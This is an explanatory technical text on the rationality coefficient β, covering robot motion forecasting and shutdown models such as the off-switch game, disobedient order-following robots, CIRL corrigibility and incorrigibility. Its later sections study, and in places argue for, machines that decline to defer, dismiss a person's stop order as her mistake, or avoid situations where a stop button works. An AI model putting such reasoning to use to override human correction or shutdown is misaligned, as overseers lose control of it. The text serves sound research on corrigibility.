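We can try the rule on the woman walking to the library, using only two values, 0.05 and 10. As before, a step in the right direction is worth 2 more than a step in the wrong one:

| What the robot has seen | Probability that β = 10 | Predicted chance that the next step is towards the library |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 76% |
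| Three steps towards the library | 87% | 94% |
| Then one step away from it | Practically 0 | 52% |

One surprising step makes the forecast almost even. Without modification, the update would then need 27 steps towards the library to bring the two values back to even odds. Fisac and colleagues avoid this by letting the probabilities drift back towards equality between observations, so that older evidence counts for less. If the probabilities move a tenth of the way back before each step, four steps are enough.

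To plan a flight, the drone predicts the walker's future positions under each β and weights the predictions by b(β). It rejects any point on its path where the probability of a collision exceeds 1%. A lower β spreads her predicted positions over more of the room, so the drone has to leave more space around her. Fisac and colleagues call β "model confidence" because a low value may only mean that the walker knows something that the drone's model leaves out. The drone can leave her more space without identifying the missing information.

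They recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them in a simulation with the drone. They compared the updated β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10:

| Setting | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Clear floor and a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill that the drone doesn't know about | Greatest with the updated β | Shortest with the updated β |
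| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with the updated β |

The results support updating β over fixing it at either extreme, but Fisac and colleagues did not test a moderate fixed value. The walks were also recordings, so the people in them could not react to the drone.

A low β also leaves the drone unprepared for some surprises. At β = 0, the model treats every step as an independent coin toss, so it assigns a probability of about 0.1% to ten steps west in a row, well under the 1% threshold. Yet a person walking to a shop that the drone doesn't know about would take those ten steps. The drone's protection comes from repeating the forecast as the person approaches, rather than from any single forecast.

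A later paper, *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022), applies the idea to cars. In one scene, a car crosses a junction at 21 metres per second while another driver pulls out past a stop sign. A neural network predicts that the other driver will stay put, because the cars around him have stopped. With confidence updating, the first car detects the danger 47.8 metres before the stop line, about 2.3 seconds away. Without it, the car detects the danger at 5.83 metres and crashes despite full braking. So the method can also help with predictors other than the Boltzmann rule, though this is a single scene.

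*Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) estimates confidence in its prediction model from only the most recent steps. Its β is the reverse of the usual rationality coefficient, so a higher value means less confidence in the model, and an infinite value means ignoring it.

### Letting a person decide

If a person can stop a robot, the rationality coefficient β also determines how much her decision is worth. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot considering an action worth U to a person. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a reward of 0, or propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot aims to maximise her reward.

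If the human chooses perfectly, waiting is never worse than the robot's other options, because she blocks exactly the harmful actions. If the robot also thinks U could be positive or negative, waiting is strictly better.

Now let U be +1 with probability 0.7 and −1 with probability 0.3, and let the person follow the Boltzmann rule. Allowing the action is worth U to her and stopping it is worth 0, so she decides correctly with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). The robot's two main options are worth

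Acting at once: 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4

Deferring: 0.7 × p − 0.3 × (1 − p) = p − 0.3

Deferring is better only if p exceeds 0.7, which requires β to exceed ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3), or about 0.85:

| β | Chance that she decides correctly | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.32 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.58 |
| Infinity | 100% | 0.70 |

In this example, the robot should defer when the person is more likely to be right than its own best guess. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable she has to be. If it gives the action a 90% chance of being good, her β must exceed 2.2 for the robot to defer, and at 99% it must exceed 4.6. Higher stakes lower the threshold. With payoffs of +3 and −3, the original threshold falls to 0.28, provided that her β does not change with the payoffs.

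Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also derive a formula for a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (They define β as a temperature, the inverse of the coefficient used here.) The advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

σ² × (average slope of her approval curve) − |μ| × (probability that she overrides the robot's best guess)

The slope measures how quickly her chance of allowing the action rises with its value. The first term is what the robot gains because her decision depends on U. The second is what it would lose if she overrode it at random. A more uncertain robot has more reason to wait, but in the paper's simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified earned less reward, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

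The calculation doesn't need the Boltzmann rule or a normal distribution. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any belief and any pattern of human error. Their printed condition contains slips, but their definitions imply that deferring beats acting at once when

(chance of harm) × (chance that she stops it) × (average harm) > (chance of benefit) × (chance that she blocks it) × (average benefit)

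The rate at which a person approves bad actions is separate from the rate at which she stops good ones. Both rates are very different for someone who approves almost everything and someone who stops actions whenever she is nervous. A single β can hide that difference, so it is better to measure both rates directly.

### Which mistake is cautious

Underestimating β is usually the safer mistake when a machine infers a reward, but in the off-switch game it makes the machine overrule the person. The first example, with payoffs of +1 and −1, gives these results:

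| True β | Assumed β̂ | What the machine does | Average reward | How often a harmful action goes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Defers | 0.58 | 4% |
| 2 | 0.5 | Acts at once | 0.40 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Acts at once | 0.40 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 2 | Defers | 0.32 | 11% |

Overestimating β also has a drawback, because an unreliable person blocks many good actions. But she stays in control, and harmful actions go ahead less often.

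In the example of the woman choosing between the tram and the bus, one estimate can have both effects. Her mixed choices led the assistant to estimate β at 0.5, so it didn't buy a season ticket. If it used the same estimate in the off-switch game, it would value deferring to her at 0.32 and act without asking. A designer therefore can't use one low β̂ to make the assistant cautious in both tasks.

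### Orders that the machine can ignore

In the off-switch game, a robot that waits for the person's decision must accept it. Milli and colleagues instead consider a robot that receives an order in every round and can disobey it. They compare a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's reward from her orders and does what seems best for her.

With a correct model, the second robot does at least as well on average, and better unless the person is perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to obey only the orders that are best for her. These theorems make a reasonable case for some disobedience, such as when a child switches a self-driving car to manual by accident, but they also require the robot to know β.

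If β is uncertain, the robot can dismiss an order to stop as the person's mistake. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to an action being worth +1 and 1% to it being worth −1, and the person tells it to stop. If her β is known to be 5, the probability that the action is good falls to 40%, so the robot stops. If β = 0.5 and β = 5 are equally likely beforehand, the order raises the probability that her β is 0.5 to 96%. The probability that the action is good is then still 96%, so the robot ignores her. Lowering β after a surprise made the drone keep its distance, but here it makes the robot follow its own estimate over the person's correction.

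Milli and colleagues find that a robot can avoid some of this trouble by using the reward with the highest likelihood instead of the posterior average, because a wrong β̂ then only rescales the inferred reward. This robot is also at least as likely as any other reward-inferring robot to obey its first order. The theorem establishing this needs a limit on the size of the reward weights, because after one order the likelihood keeps rising as the weights grow. If the limit still constrains the weights after many orders, the robot can become sensitive to β̂ again, as in the earlier example of shortness and quiet.

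Getting β right doesn't help if the robot leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot compares three routes by length alone, and a woman tells it to take the one of middle length because it is shady. The middle route won't come out best whatever weight the robot gives to length, so the robot will never follow her order. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, robots that lacked relevant features disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than the robot that always obeyed.

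Milli and colleagues have the robot test whether its list of features is incomplete. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the reward inferred from that order alone would have led it to obey. If it often would not have, the list is probably incomplete, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

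### Objections to the off-switch game

The game assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the machine knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that without this assumption, a machine may do better by not always deferring, even to a perfectly rational person. In their example, a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0, and only the machine knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely:

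| Her version | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the machine always asks, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which earns 1 on average. If it runs legacy code immediately and asks only about modern code, they earn 7/4. If it tells her which code it has, she can approve only the code that works on her version, and they earn 2. Garber and colleagues prove that the machine can always defer without loss if it can communicate everything it observes. But giving the person only a little more information sometimes makes it optimal for the machine to defer less.

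The game also lasts one round, and asking doesn't reduce the reward. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, change both assumptions. With 100 rounds, a machine told "switch off" after its first proposal has 99 more chances to find something useful, so staying on has the higher expected reward. They fix this by letting the person answer "wait", so she can reject one proposal without saying "switch off". Questions that reduce the reward are harder to deal with. With β = 2 in the worked example, asking gains 0.18, so a machine that maximises reward won't ask if the time the person spends answering is worth more than that. Freedman and Gleave reply that most of the machines in their examples fail gently, by pausing or seeking more information, and rarely carry out the action that the person rejected.

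Human error is a more basic difficulty. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a machine of this type respects shutdown requests under certain conditions, one of which is that the person never makes an unnecessary request. A Boltzmann-rational person with any finite β sometimes makes one. It is also not obvious that a machine should obey everyone, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise with their example of a car driving a toddler to preschool. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore defines the problem relative to particular circumstances. A designer could use this approach to decide in advance whose orders count, instead of leaving the machine to judge from its estimate of β.

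The most serious objection is that the machine's model may be wrong. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a machine that chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a programming error makes the machine count the loss as a gain. A machine with the error takes the risky option whatever the person orders, so the person loses 50 in 5% of cases. Even if everything else goes well, the average result is −1.05. A stop button doesn't help because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. If the designer hard-codes obedience to the button, the person can average 0.9.

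Freedman and Gleave respond that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey answers that a stop button exists for exactly those failures, and that one small piece of code is easier to verify than a whole model of what humans want. Hard-coding also has limits, since a faulty machine may find a way to avoid situations where the button works.

The worked example suggests how much this protection is worth. With β = 0.5, the machine calculates that acting at once beats deferring by 0.08. Now suppose the harmful outcome is worth −10, but the machine believes it is worth −1. The person knows the true value, so she still stops the harmful action 99.3% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.42 and acting at once −2.3, a difference of 2.7. The machine should therefore let her decide if the chance of such an error is above about 3%, even though it calculates that acting at once is better.
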